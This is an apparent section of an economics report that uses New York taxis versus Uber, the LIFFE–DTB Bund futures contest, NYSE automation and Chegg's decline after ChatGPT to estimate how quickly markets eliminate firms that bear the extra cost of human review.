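Green taxis and liveries help to separate the effect of the medallion from the other causes. Green taxis, which the city introduced in 2013 for areas outside central Manhattan, charged metered fares but needed only a cheap permit. Their trips fell by 42 per cent between 2016 and early 2018, while yellow taxi trips fell by 18 per cent. Liveries, neighbourhood car services that passengers traditionally book by telephone, set their own fares and faced no limit on numbers, much like Uber. According to the TLC's *State of Industry* (2023), they made 3.1 million trips in May 2016, 1.4 million in May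 2019 and 0.7 million in May 2023. Black cars, which rely more on corporate accounts, made slightly more trips in 2019 than in 2016.

Cars without medallions did worse than cars with them. Yellow taxis had the exclusive right to street hails in the busiest part of Manhattan, which presumably protected them, as the rules for new factories protected some old ones. The livery figures may overstate the damage, since a livery driver could use the same licence to drive for Uber. Even so, those figures make it hard to blame the taxis' decline mainly on regulation.

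### A better service

Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared the share of working time that taxi drivers and drivers for UberX, Uber's basic service, spent with a paying passenger. In Boston, the share was 32 per cent for taxi drivers and 46 per cent for UberX drivers. Averaged over five cities, using miles instead of hours where necessary, the share was 38 per cent higher for UberX drivers. An UberX driver could therefore charge 28 per cent less than a taxi driver and take in as much per hour.

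New York was the exception. Its taxi drivers already had a passenger nearly half the time, and UberX drivers did only 3.5 to 5.3 per cent better, probably because passengers in such a dense city can easily hail a taxi on the street. At the responsiveness measured among factories and airlines, a 5 per cent handicap would produce a growth gap of 1 or 2 percentage points a year, but the actual gap was 60 points.

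The timing and source of the study's data affect the comparison. The taxi data for New York are from 2013, before Uber had taken many customers, and the Uber data are from 2014 and 2015. In Seattle, the share of miles that taxis drove with a passenger fell from 46 to 33 per cent in one year, and Cramer and Krueger suggest that competition from Uber may have caused this. Losing customers can thus make a producer less efficient, as it did for the older airlines. Uber supplied its own half of the data, and Krueger had earlier written a paper that the company commissioned.

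Ride-hailing apps let passengers book from indoors, know that a car was coming, and get a car in parts of the city where taxis rarely passed. Planetizen reports that in a six-month sample of early Uber trips, 22 per cent began outside Manhattan, compared with 14 per cent of taxi trips. Taxis could copy the technology, and the TLC approved several apps for booking them, but passengers preferred the app with the most cars. Between 2016 and 2018, the taxi apps received an average of only 73 requests a day in the neighbourhood that used them most.

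Uber also found it easier to put drivers on the road. A taxi driver typically pays a fixed lease for the medallion and keeps all the fares, whereas an Uber driver pays only a share of the fares. The lease is cheaper for a driver whose weekly fares exceed

break-even fares = lease / commission rate

If a taxi lease costs $200 a week and Uber takes a 25 per cent commission, the two cost a driver the same at $800 in weekly fares, or 40 hours of driving at $20 an hour. A driver who works 15 hours takes $300 in fares and would pay $75 to Uber or $200 for the lease. Schneider cites research finding that 42 per cent of UberX drivers in New York worked fewer than 15 hours a week. Few of them could have made a living from a leased taxi, and with Uber they could choose to work only when demand was high.

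In *Uber versus Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021) offered randomly chosen Uber drivers in Boston the chance to pay a weekly lease instead of the commission. Many drivers who would have earned more with the lease refused it, apparently because they disliked starting the week in debt. Angrist and colleagues calculate that, with a $200 lease, the option of paying a commission was worth nearly a third of the average driver's Uber earnings. Hall worked for Uber, and people who had chosen to drive for Uber may dislike leases more than taxi drivers do. Even so, the result suggests that a company can attract workers by removing a fixed cost they bear, without paying them more.

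### Fares below cost

Uber's accounts show operating losses of about $3 billion in 2016, when customers spent about $19 billion through its apps. To break even, it would have had to charge roughly 16 per cent more that year, 12 per cent more in 2017 and 6 per cent more in 2018. These figures are worldwide and include food delivery and research on driverless cars, so they don't measure the subsidy on a ride in New York, which may have been larger or smaller.

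A 16 per cent price difference is about 15 log points. Even at 0.43, the highest responsiveness found among airlines, that difference would explain a growth gap of about 6 points a year, a tenth of the actual gap. Passengers who compare prices on a phone may switch much more readily than this figure implies. But Uber made its first yearly operating profit in 2023, and taxis did not regain their old share after Uber stopped selling at a loss. By then thousands of medallions were out of use and passengers were used to the app.

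A firm that keeps human oversight could face the same problem if investors are subsidizing the growth of its start-up rivals. Its disadvantage would be its extra costs plus the subsidy, for as long as the subsidy lasted.

### Who bore the loss

Medallion owners lost the most. If every medallion fell from $1 million to $200,000, owners lost about $11 billion on paper, though many had bought long before the peak. Prices had risen fivefold between 2002 and 2014, largely because lenders were willing to finance purchases, so some of the loss would have happened without Uber. Many owners were drivers who had borrowed most of the price and still owed it after the collapse. A relief programme for owners of six or fewer medallions has forgiven over $472 million of debt since March 2021, according to the City of New York. Hines put a typical owner's payments on the car and medallion loan combined at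 about $25,000 a year, before fuel, maintenance and insurance.

The trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (2025) reported that in August 2025, 3,196 medallions were in storage and about 10,390 taxis were working. Each working taxi made about 13 trips a day that year, half as many as in 2016.

Drivers who leased their medallions lost less, partly because the TLC raised fares in 2022. A full-time yellow taxi driver's median pay before expenses rose from $50 an hour in 2019 to about $60 in 2025, but consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so hourly pay fell slightly in real terms. Median yearly earnings rose from $55,000 in 2019 to $60,000 in 2024 but fell by about a tenth after inflation, according to TLC council testimony published as citymeetings.nyc's *TLC industry overview and trip statistics* (2025). Neither comparison covers 2014 to 2019, when taxis lost most of their share.

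Anyone who holds an asset tied to the old way of working faces the same risk. For a firm that keeps human reviewers, the nearest equivalent is the reviewers' training, which would lose value if fewer firms wanted it.

### The vehicle cap and the pay floor

The mayor proposed a limit on ride-hailing cars in 2015 and dropped it after Uber campaigned against it. The council passed a limit in August 2018. Taxis would lose more than half of their share during a three-year delay at the half-life measured from 2016 to early 2018.

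Under the 2018 law, the TLC stopped issuing most new licences for booked cars. The number of these cars fell from 120,126 in August 2019 to 103,618 in February 2026, according to the TLC's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination*. Almost all new licences are for wheelchair-accessible cars. Since 2019, a separate rule has set the minimum that Uber and Lyft must pay drivers for each minute and mile of a trip. The TLC has raised this minimum six times for inflation and twice more by amending the rule. The median pay of full-time app drivers, before expenses, rose from $46 an hour in 2019 to $61 in 2025, an increase of about 5 per cent after inflation.

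The companies reduced what the pay rule cost them by blocking drivers from logging in at quiet times. Some drivers said they had lost nearly half their income. The TLC restricted these lockouts in 2025.

Ride-hailing's growth slowed sharply after the cap. Trips grew by about 49 per cent a year (in logarithms) between 2016 and early 2018, and by an average of 1.4 per cent a year from then to 2025. The cap probably explains a large part of the slowdown, because trips were still growing at more than 40 per cent a year in the months before it, with little sign of a natural limit. Growth would have slowed eventually without the cap, and the pandemic also reduced travel in the city in 2020.

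The cap did much less for taxis. Their trips fell at the same average rate after early 2018 as before, though the pandemic makes that comparison unreliable too. The ride-hailing companies' share of all trips still rose from 60 to 76 per cent. The cap stopped the companies from adding cars, but passengers who already preferred the apps kept using them. The city also left most of the taxis' own burdens in place and, since 2024, has required any car that newly becomes a taxi to be wheelchair accessible, though the TLC offers owners grants towards the cost.

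Taxis have since recovered a little. Their trips rose by 7.5 per cent in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2025, when ride-hailing grew by only 1.7 per cent. A new toll on driving into central Manhattan has helped, because it adds $1.50 to a ride-hailing trip but only 75 cents to a taxi trip. The bigger reason may be that Uber now passes some of its customers' requests to taxis. In the latest month with TLC figures, it forwarded over 800,000 requests in Manhattan. If taxis completed 70 per cent of them, as they did with app requests in 2018, they would make nearly 7 million of these trips a year, about as many as they gained in 2025.

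Many taxis therefore survive as suppliers to the company that took their customers. Firms that keep human reviewers might survive in a similar way by doing work for automated rivals, but the rivals would decide how much work to send them.

The cap also protected Uber and Lyft from newcomers. Four companies ran large ride-hailing services in New York in 2018, and only these two still do. A limit on firms without oversight could similarly protect the first such firms from newcomers if it came after they had grown large.

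## Trading floors and electronic exchanges

In 1998 a London trading floor lost almost all of its biggest market in about seven months to a German exchange that was only slightly cheaper to use. By comparison, New York's yellow taxis lost half their market share in under three years. People on the London floor handled every trade, while the German exchange matched buyers and sellers by computer. The floor traders weren't overseers, because they carried out the trades instead of checking them. But like human reviewers, they added a cost and a delay that a rival without them could avoid.

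### How London lost the Bund

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a set date. Banks and funds use futures on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond, to hedge against or bet on changes in interest rates. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) began trading a Bund future in 1988. Its members traded by open outcry, shouting and signalling to each other in a pit. Seventeen German banks founded an electronic exchange, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), in Frankfurt in January 1990, and it launched an almost identical contract that November. DTB became part of Eurex in 1998.

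DTB needed help from its owners to get started. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) describes poor volumes in the first days and little interest outside Germany. In 1991 the leading German banks agreed to act as market makers on DTB, standing ready to buy or sell at any time, and later committed themselves to volume targets. DTB's share of Bund trading rose to almost 20 per cent by July 1991 and was about 30 per cent from 1992 to 1996.

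At first only firms with an office in Germany could join DTB. Dutch and French traders gained access in 1994, and from January 1996 an EU directive let firms anywhere in the Union trade on DTB from their own offices. LIFFE's members still had to keep staff in London. DTB also put terminals in the United States, which accounted for 18 per cent of its Bund trading by October 1997, according to Pirrong's *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005).

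The table combines figures from these two studies with those that The Independent printed during the contest.

| Date | LIFFE's share of Bund futures trading |
|---|---|
| January to summer 1997 | 65–70% |
| December 1997 | 50–60% |
| About February 1998 | 39% |
| March 1998 | About 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| July 1998 | Under 5% |
| October 1998 | Under 0.1% |

The figure for December 1997 is a range because Pirrong gives DTB 40 per cent of the market that month, while Cantillon and Yin put the two exchanges almost level.

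In 1997 LIFFE shrank relative to DTB with a half-life of one to three years, depending on which December figure is right. Between February and April 1998 the growth gap was

(ln(39/61) − ln(19/81)) / (2/12) ≈ 6.0

or 600 percentage points a year, ten times the gap between New York's taxis and ride-hailing. LIFFE's half-life relative to DTB was then about six weeks.

### The difference in cost

| | LIFFE | DTB |
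|---|---|---|
| Exchange fee per contract, 1997 | $0.66 | $0.33 |
| Exchange fee per contract, 1998 | $0.33 from late March | $0.17, up to a cap |
| Cost of joining | Price of a share in the exchange | DM 102,000 until the end of 1997, then nothing |
| Yearly membership fee | About DM 9,000 | DM 34,000 until the end of 1997, then nothing |

In September 1997 DTB and LIFFE both stopped charging fees on Bund trades for the rest of the year. On 1 January 1998 DTB capped each member's trading fees at DM 4,500 a year. At DM 0.50 a contract, a member reached the cap after 9,000 contracts and paid nothing for further trades that year. DTB's share rose 17 percentage points that month, its largest monthly gain. LIFFE did not cut its fees until 27 March.

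Fees were a small part of the cost of trading. The smallest possible change in the Bund future's price was worth DM 25 per contract, or 50 times DTB's fee. A trader who moved the price against himself by one step lost far more than he could save on fees. Traders call a market liquid if they can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price, and a market with more trading is usually more liquid.

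Pirrong estimated the cost of a large order on each exchange, including fees and its effect on the price. For an order of 100 contracts, LIFFE was about $4 per contract cheaper in October 1997, but DTB was about 15 cents cheaper in November and about 50 cents cheaper after the fee cut in January. By March, an order of 200 contracts cost about $6 per contract less on DTB. DTB's advantage grew mainly because trading had moved there.

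Pirrong estimates that when the market tipped, DTB's advantage was about 3 per cent of the total cost of a trade in his introduction, and under 1 per cent in his results. If growth were as responsive as measured among US factories, a 3 per cent cost disadvantage would produce a growth gap of 0.4 percentage points a year, less than a thousandth of the actual gap.

These figures leave out brokers' costs. On the floor, one broker spoke to the client and another stood in the pit, and staff processed the trades by hand. Price Waterhouse, the accounting firm, estimated that carrying out a trade by open outcry cost about three times as much as doing it electronically. Pirrong had no data on what brokers charged, so his figures understate the real difference in cost.

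### Why a small advantage took the whole market

Traders want to be where other traders are, because they are more likely to find someone there to trade with at a good price. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that each user makes the service more valuable to the others. Each trader who leaves therefore makes the market worse for those who stay.

In a simple example, the cost of a trade has two parts:

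cost per trade = handling cost + $2 / share of trading

The second part is the cost of thin trading, which rises as an exchange loses share. Suppose handling costs $6 on a trading floor and $5 on an electronic exchange.

| Floor's share of trading | Cost on the floor | Cost on the electronic exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $8.86 | $11.67 |
| 60% | $9.33 | $10.00 |
| 56% | $9.57 | $9.55 |
| 50% | $10.00 | $9.00 |
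| 30% | $12.67 | $7.86 |
| 10% | $26.00 | $7.22 |

When the floor has 70 per cent of trading, it is cheaper for its customers even though its handling costs more, so nobody wants to leave. The electronic exchange would have to cut its price by $2.81 to attract them. If a group of banks moves its orders to the electronic exchange for reasons of its own and the floor's share falls to 50 per cent, the floor becomes $1 more expensive than its rival, and some other traders leave too. At 30 per cent it is $4.81 more expensive, and more leave. The tipping point is a share of about 56 per cent, above which trading returns to the floor and below which the floor loses all of it.

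The numbers are invented, but people in the business put the tipping point at a similar level. Pirrong quotes a former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on a competitor's growing share: "At 45 percent you've already lost."

The example also suggests why DTB was stuck for years and then won quickly. Bund trading grew more than tenfold in the 1990s. Pirrong found that extra trading makes a market much more liquid when volume is low but hardly more liquid when volume is high. If the market in the example grows tenfold, the cost of thin trading falls to a tenth, or 20 cents divided by the exchange's share. The floor's tipping point then rises from 56 to 84 per cent. A floor with 70 per cent of trading would therefore lose its business in the larger market, though it would have kept it in the smaller one, even if neither exchange's handling cost changed.

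The two exchanges could coexist for so long because real traders differed more than those in the example. A German bank with a stake in DTB, for instance, had reasons to trade there that a London fund did not. In volatile periods, trading tended to move to LIFFE's floor. Breedon and Holland (1998), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that trading costs were similar on the two exchanges but that trades were larger on the floor.

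### Newcomers and members of both exchanges

Cantillon and Yin collected the membership records of both exchanges from 1990 to 1999 and grouped offices of the same company. Most of the firms that joined DTB had belonged to neither exchange. DTB attracted 285 of these newcomers, almost four times as many as LIFFE did. At most 75 companies that belonged to LIFFE also joined DTB, and no more than 11 of those then left LIFFE. About 50 of the newcomers had joined when DTB opened, before it traded the Bund.

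DTB therefore grew for years without taking many members from LIFFE. Trading could still move very quickly at the end, because a firm that belonged to both exchanges could send its next order to either. LIFFE's Bund volume fell from 3.23 million contracts in March 1998 to 1.56 million in April.

The 2007 paper concluded that DTB won mainly because the rules on access were eased, which let an electronic exchange recruit members across Europe. The version that replaced it, Cantillon and Yin's *Competition between Exchanges* (2010), found that access had helped DTB only a little, and stressed the other products that each exchange offered. Trading the Bund accounted for only 10 to 17 per cent of the extra profit that a firm made from membership. Cantillon and Yin also estimated that the market would have tipped a few years sooner if firms had been unable to join both exchanges, because more of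 LIFFE's members would then have left it. The 2010 version is an unfinished draft, so this estimate is tentative.

Brokers also weakened the network effect. A firm that didn't belong to LIFFE could still trade there by paying a broker, so it did not have to base its choice of exchange on where other firms were members.

### LIFFE survived without its floor

In March 1998 LIFFE announced that it would cut fees and build an electronic system to run alongside the floor by the end of 1999. Its share of Bund trading had fallen to 39 per cent in February, according to The Independent. In April DTB wrote to every LIFFE member offering a free six-month trial with a computer terminal and software (Patterson, 1998, *Outcry over Germans' offer to Liffe members*). When the June contract expired, LIFFE's traders held a minute's silence. They traded about 31,000 Bund contracts that day, against 270,800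 on DTB, according to The Independent.

Losing the Bund didn't close LIFFE. It still led in futures on short-term interest rates, and the CFTC's *Top 10 World Futures and Option Exchanges* shows that its total volume fell only from 197.9 million contracts in 1997 to 186.5 million in 1998. In 1999 it became an all-electronic exchange. The threat that traders in its remaining products would also move to a rival presumably hastened the decision. Floor trading had disappeared from LIFFE within about two years of the price war, but it was still one of the largest exchanges in the world.

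The Bund contest was unusual, and most attempts to repeat it failed. Eurex tried to take US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade in the early 2000s but gained only a trivial share in the first months. The Chicago exchange had cut its fees just before Eurex launched, and no group of banks in America had committed to trading on Eurex. Pirrong concludes that an entrant can win only if it controls enough trading to match the incumbent's liquidity and the incumbent fails to respond to its price cuts.

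### The New York Stock Exchange

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1 per cent of trading in its listed companies in January 2005 and 25.1 per cent in October 2009, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). People on the NYSE floor handled most of the exchange's trading by hand until October 2006, when it opened its quotations to fully automatic trading.

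US exchanges were not allowed to trade a share at a worse price than another exchange was displaying. This rule had protected the New York trading floor, because a fast electronic exchange sometimes had to wait while a person there dealt with an order. In 2005 the SEC ended this protection for prices that only a person could act on. NYSE's average time to complete a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Brokers also charged less for electronic trades. Institutional Investor's *Trading Addition by Subtraction* put the commission at 2 cents a share or less, about half that on orders that needed a person.

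NYSE's share of trading in NYSE-listed shares had fallen to 25.6 per cent by November 2008, according to company figures in DerivSource's *European Interest Rate Products ADV Increases 31.2% Versus Prior Year*. From January 2005 to that date, its trading volume grew about 63 percentage points a year more slowly than that of other venues, close to the gap of 60 for taxis. The share then stopped falling because NYSE had automated too. Total trading in NYSE-listed shares almost tripled, from 2.1 billion shares a day in 2005 to 5.9 billion in 2009, so the number NYSE handled fell by only about a tenth.

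The company also owned an all-electronic exchange, NYSE Arca. Across all its markets, the company handled 36.8 per cent of trading in NYSE-listed shares in November 2009. A few people kept a role on the old exchange through designated market makers, firms with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares. These firms took part in 8.6 per cent of the old exchange's trading.

Trading in US shares stayed divided among many venues, whereas Bund trading moved to a single exchange. In September 2009 no exchange had more than 19.4 per cent of trading in US shares, and more than 200 brokers and about 32 private trading systems competed with the exchanges. US rules link these venues by requiring each exchange to publish its best prices and generally barring trades at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. A small exchange with the best price for 100 shares will therefore get the next order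 for 100 shares. Traders benefit from the size of the whole linked market wherever they send their orders, so a trader who leaves one exchange does little harm to those who stay.

### Superstar firms

Most industries have weaker network effects than exchanges do, but in many of them sales have still been shifting towards the leading firms. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, studied US business censuses from 1982 to 2012. Over that period, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15 to about 30 per cent in the average retail industry, and from about 38 to about 43 per cent in the average manufacturing industry. Concentration rose most in industries where technology was advancing fastest. Autor and colleagues suggest that customers have become more sensitive to price and quality, partly because they can compare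 sellers more easily. In the model with differentiated products, this would mean a rise in σ.

These shifts were slow. The top four retailers grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest. At that rate, the rest would take 23 years to halve in size relative to the top four. In manufacturing, the gap was 0.7 points, and halving would take about a century.

Autor and colleagues also found that the share of income going to workers fell mainly because sales moved to firms where that share was already low, while it changed much less at the typical firm. This looks like selection against firms that spend heavily on people, whereas Dosi and colleagues found that selection played only a small role in productivity growth. But a large firm spreads its head office costs over more sales and can often charge a bigger mark-up. Both lower its labour share even if it uses as many people as its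 rivals to do the same work, so the finding does not show that firms gained customers by cutting staff.

The gap between the best firms and the others has also widened. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), in *The Best versus the Rest*, compared the most productive 5 per cent of firms in each industry across the richer countries with the rest. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8 per cent a year among the leaders and 0.6 per cent among the rest, so the gap grew by about 26 log points in twelve years. The leaders were not always the same firms, because each year's group was that year's most productive 5 per cent.

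### Whether a leader can afford oversight

When leaders pull away from the rest, a firm with extra costs may fall behind quickly, but a firm that already leads has more protection than it used to. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) found that the risk of one of the largest firms in a US industry losing its place to a rival rose from 1970 to about 2000 and then fell sharply. They link the fall to the leaders' heavy spending on their own software, which smaller competitors found hard to match. This agrees with the fall in responsiveness that Decker and colleagues measured among US businesses after 2000.

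Network effects protect a leader even more. For the two exchanges in the example, the table shows the largest cost handicap the leader could carry before its customers would gain by leaving. It assumes that both exchanges otherwise have the same $5 handling cost. The handicap is given as a share of what a trade on the leading exchange would otherwise cost the customer.

| Leader's share of trading | Largest handicap it can carry | If the market is ten times as large |
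|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 3% |
| 70% | 48% | 7% |
| 90% | 246% | 34% |

A leader with 70 per cent of a small market could pay for almost any form of human oversight except having a person repeat the whole job, but a leader with 55 per cent of a large market could barely afford the 1 to 2 per cent that full human review might cost a software company. Without a large lead, the same network effect would make even cheap oversight dangerous.

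A market leader's position also protects it if it has no human oversight. A new platform that advertised human review would face the same barrier DTB faced in 1990. It would need customers who, like the German banks, were willing to use it before it was the best choice. Governments and large insurers might be such customers, because they buy a lot and are held responsible for mistakes.

### AI markets that could tip

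Most work that firms are giving to AI has weak network effects. An insurer that pays a contractor to process claims gains almost nothing from the contractor's other clients. A contractor with costly reviewers could still lose customers quickly, as the taxis did, if its rivals were also faster or more convenient. But each departure would not raise costs for the remaining clients, so a handicap of 1 or 2 per cent could not set off a collapse.

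A marketplace where AI agents buy and sell on people's behalf would be much more like an exchange. Buyers' agents would go where there were most sellers, and sellers' agents where there were most buyers. If one marketplace made a person approve every purchase and another of similar size did not, the delay alone might be enough to move most trading to the faster one. But if agents could search several marketplaces at once, the market would probably split, as US share trading did, and a marketplace with human approval could keep the customers who wanted it.

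The makers of AI models fall somewhere in between. Developers build tools around a popular model, which gives others a reason to choose it. A company with more users may also collect more data to improve its system. But customers can buy from several model makers at once, much as traders could belong to both LIFFE and DTB, and many reach the models through another firm's software, which acts like a broker. Each arrangement slowed tipping among exchanges or made it less likely, so a model maker that spent a few per cent more than its rivals on oversight would probably lose share gradually.

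In a market that has tipped, oversight must either be quick enough for customers not to notice or apply to every competitor. By 2010, some US exchanges were completing trades in less than a thousandth of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. People can still set limits in advance and stop trading when something goes wrong. In January 2010 the SEC proposed requiring risk controls at every broker that trades directly on an exchange or lets its customers do so.

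## Chegg and AI chatbots

Chegg, an American education company, sold students answers to their homework questions for a monthly fee. According to Chegg's *2023 Annual Report*, it had more than 100 million pieces of learning content from 150,000 experts. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that would attempt the same questions for free. Chegg's revenue halved over the next three years.

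Chegg's experts wrote answers rather than supervising an AI system, so their pay was not an oversight cost, but the case is still useful for measuring how fast market selection works. London's trading floor lost trading in Bund futures to an exchange that was only slightly cheaper, because traders go where other traders are. Students gain little from using the same homework service as each other, so they left Chegg one at a time, for rivals that were far cheaper.

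### Revenue, subscribers and staff

The 2024 and 2025 revenue figures below come from Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing with the SEC, and the others come from its earlier reports. The 2021 figures are calculated from the growth rates Chegg reported a year later. The subscriber numbers for 2023 and 2024 come from Barchart (2025).

| Year | Revenue | Change | Half-life at that rate | Subscribers in the last quarter |
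|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $775 million | – | – | 4.6 million |
| 2022 | $767 million | −1% | About 70 years | 5.0 million |
| 2023 | $716 million | −7% | 10 years | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | $618 million | −14% | 4.7 years | 3.6 million |
| 2025 | $377 million | −39% | 1.4 years | 2.6 million (April to June) |

From 2022 to 2025 as a whole, the half-life of revenue was

0.69 × 3 / ln(766.9/376.9) ≈ 2.9 years

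The comparable figure for New York's yellow taxi trips was 6.3 years. By the end of 2025 Chegg was shrinking much faster than its three-year average. Chegg (2026) reported revenue of $72.7 million for the last quarter, 49 per cent less than a year earlier. Excluding language lessons and workplace courses, which grew, quarterly revenue fell from about $128 million to $55 million, a half-life of ten months.

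Chegg had 1,271 employees at the end of 2024 and 595 a year later. Google's finance page listed 580 in August 2026. These numbers probably leave out most of the experts, since Chegg had over a hundred times as many experts as employees. The loss of human work was therefore presumably much larger than the layoffs.

Chegg's shares have lost almost all their value since 2 November 2021, when they closed at $32.12. At that price, today's 111 million shares would have been worth $3.6 billion, and Chegg had more shares then. The company was worth less than $200 million in February 2025, according to NBC Connecticut, and $88 million in August 2026.

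Chegg's share price started to collapse a year before ChatGPT was released. It fell by 49 per cent in one day in November 2021, after Chegg reported fewer enrolments than investors expected, according to Glancy Prongay & Murray, a law firm that represents shareholders. Their lawsuit claims that the pandemic had inflated Chegg's growth by sending students home to study. Some of the later decline would probably have happened without AI, although revenue was nearly flat in 2022 and fell mostly after 2023.

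### The price and cost gap

Chegg's subscription revenue per subscriber was about $12 a month at the end of 2022 and, based on figures in Chegg (2025), $11.50 a month from April to June 2025. So Chegg hardly changed its price while it lost two-fifths of its subscribers in a year. A cut to $8 would have reduced its revenue per subscriber by a third, and Chegg would still have charged $8 more than a free chatbot. Chatbot makers can cover the cost of serving free users with money from investors and paying customers, much as Uber's investors paid for cheap rides.

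Chegg wrote in its 2023 report that answering a new question cost 75 per cent less with its own AI models, presumably compared with paying an expert. A human answer therefore cost four times as much, a handicap of 300 per cent, or 139 log points. The gap with a general-purpose chatbot may have been much wider. If an expert earned $2 for an answer and a chatbot used a cent's worth of computing power, for example, the ratio would be 200 to 1, or 530 log points.

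Both figures are far larger than the 53 log points that separate more productive plants from less productive ones in the average US manufacturing industry. If productivity is normally distributed, a median plant whose costs rose by 300 per cent would be more productive than only about one plant in 5,000, and one with a gap of 530 log points would be less productive than every other plant.

These gaps apply to new questions. Chegg could resell a stored answer at almost no cost, so its handicap on common textbook problems was much smaller. In 2024 Chegg spent $181 million on providing its services, only about 27 per cent of its total costs before write-downs. Even if its experts had worked for nothing, Chegg would still have had to charge for its engineers, marketing and management, whereas a chatbot's maker spreads such costs over every other use of the product.

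The responsiveness measured among US factories predicts Chegg's decline surprisingly well. At a responsiveness of 0.14, a gap of 139 log points gives a half-life of 3.6 years, and a gap of 530 gives 11 months. Chegg's revenue halved in about three years, and by the end it was falling fast enough to halve in one. Some of this agreement must be luck. Nobody has measured responsiveness at gaps this wide, and Chegg's rivals were growing, so its size relative to them fell much faster than its revenue. Its decline also sped up as chatbots improved and more students tried them, whereas a constant handicap would imply a steady rate.

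The model in which a firm loses customers once also predicts a collapse. A firm that charged four times its rivals' price would keep 6 per cent of its sales if σ is 3 and 0.4 per cent if σ is 5, so we can't tell from a price gap this large which model is right.

Of the oversight costs estimated earlier, only having a person approve every small insurance claim creates a handicap as large as Chegg's. Full human review of code costs far less, so Chegg's half-life doesn't indicate how quickly the market would eliminate firms that keep it.

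### Why students could leave so quickly

In 2022, 8.2 million people subscribed to Chegg at some point, but only 5.0 million were subscribers in the last quarter. Many students evidently paid for part of the year, and others graduated, so Chegg had to replace or win back a large share of its customers every year. If a firm has to replace 40 per cent of its customers each year and new sign-ups halve, it loses 20 per cent of its customers in the first year, even if nobody leaves early. A firm that replaces only 10 per cent a year would lose 5 per cent. An insurance contractor with long contracts would decline more like the second firm.

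The students who stayed seem to have valued human checking. Chegg credits the quality and accuracy of its answers for high retention, and wrote in February 2026 that more than a million students still used its main homework service. But a wrong homework answer usually loses a student a few marks, and a chatbot replies at once. Most students evidently preferred an immediate, unchecked answer to a checked one for $12 a month.

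### Google's AI summaries

Chegg also blames much of its decline on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google began showing at the top of its search results in May 2024 and expanded that August. Chegg had relied on search for new customers. It published questions where Google could find them, and students who searched for a question landed on Chegg's site, which asked them to subscribe. When a summary on Google's own page answers their question, students have no reason to click through to Chegg.

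On 24 February 2025 Chegg sued Google, alleging breaches of competition law and unjust enrichment. On the *CHGG Q4 2024 Earnings Call* that day, Chegg's chief executive, Nathan Schultz, told investors that the company would not have needed to consider a sale if Google hadn't launched the summaries. Google asked the court in July 2025 to dismiss the amended complaint, and the case was still at an early stage when Chegg filed its annual report in March 2026.

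The timing gives some support to Chegg's explanation. The company's revenue fell 24 per cent year on year in the last quarter of 2024 and 49 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Management put the fall in visits from Google at 50 per cent, according to StockStory's *CHGG Q3 Deep Dive* (2025), a stock commentary. Chegg also attributes most of the $224 million drop in its 2025 subscription revenue to reduced traffic.

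However, Chegg is suing for damages, so it has a reason to stress Google's role. Its former chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said in 2023 that ChatGPT was reducing new sign-ups, a year before Google's summaries appeared. Chatbots also improved during 2024 and 2025, so the two effects cannot be separated using Chegg's figures. Both causes were AI systems that answered questions for free, but Google also controlled the search engine through which students found Chegg. A firm with human reviewers could be in the same position if its customers found it through an automated rival's search engine or shopping assistant.

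### What Chegg tried

Chegg announced a partnership with OpenAI in April 2023 and began offering an AI-based service that September. It also built its own models, trained on its experts' answers. By 2024 AI had cut the cost of creating content by over 70 per cent, according to Quartr's *Chegg (CHGG) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2025). But Chegg admits that the new product attracted fewer students than it had hoped. Automation removed much of Chegg's cost disadvantage but left it selling something similar to what students could get free.

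Chegg earned $10.8 million in 2025 by licensing its content to other companies. This revenue replaced about a twentieth of the subscription revenue it lost that year. Chegg warns that those companies may use the content to train competing models.

Chegg hired Goldman Sachs in early 2025 to explore a sale or other options. In October it decided to stay independent, and Rosensweig returned as chief executive.

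Chegg cut about 640 jobs in two rounds in 2025 and closed its American offices. South (2025), in *Chegg Earnings*, reports that the second round, of about 388 people, was meant to save $100–110 million in 2026. The cuts didn't bring students back, but they and the company's reserves helped keep it solvent. Over 2025, its cash and investments fell from $528 million to $85 million, and its debt fell from $486 million to $54 million. A firm with the same losses and no reserves would probably have closed.

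Chegg now concentrates on language lessons and courses in workplace skills, which brought in $68.7 million in 2025, 7 per cent less than the year before. Language revenue rose by $3.6 million because of sales to employers, but revenue from workplace courses fell by $8.9 million, mainly because individuals bought fewer of them. By the last quarter, combined revenue was growing by 11 per cent a year. According to finanzen.at's *Chegg* (2026), Chegg announced in November 2026 that it had repaid its debt. It was also shedding its entire homework business.

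Chegg has therefore outlasted the work its experts did, just as LIFFE survived by closing its trading floor. At both firms, the human part of the business disappeared much faster than the company.

### Why audits have kept their price

Chegg still has to pay an independent accounting firm to audit its accounts and report on its internal controls, and it did so again for 2025, while it was losing customers. Auditors can use the same AI tools as students, but in 2025 and 2026 the price of an audit did not fall towards zero as the price of a homework answer did.

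Licensing is the main protection for auditors. In the United States, only a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board may audit a listed company, so a chatbot's report would not satisfy the law, however accurate. Chegg's listed competitors must meet the same requirement. But no law requires students to buy checked answers, and Britain makes it a crime to sell a service that completes students' assignments for them, which burdens paid help more than free chatbots.

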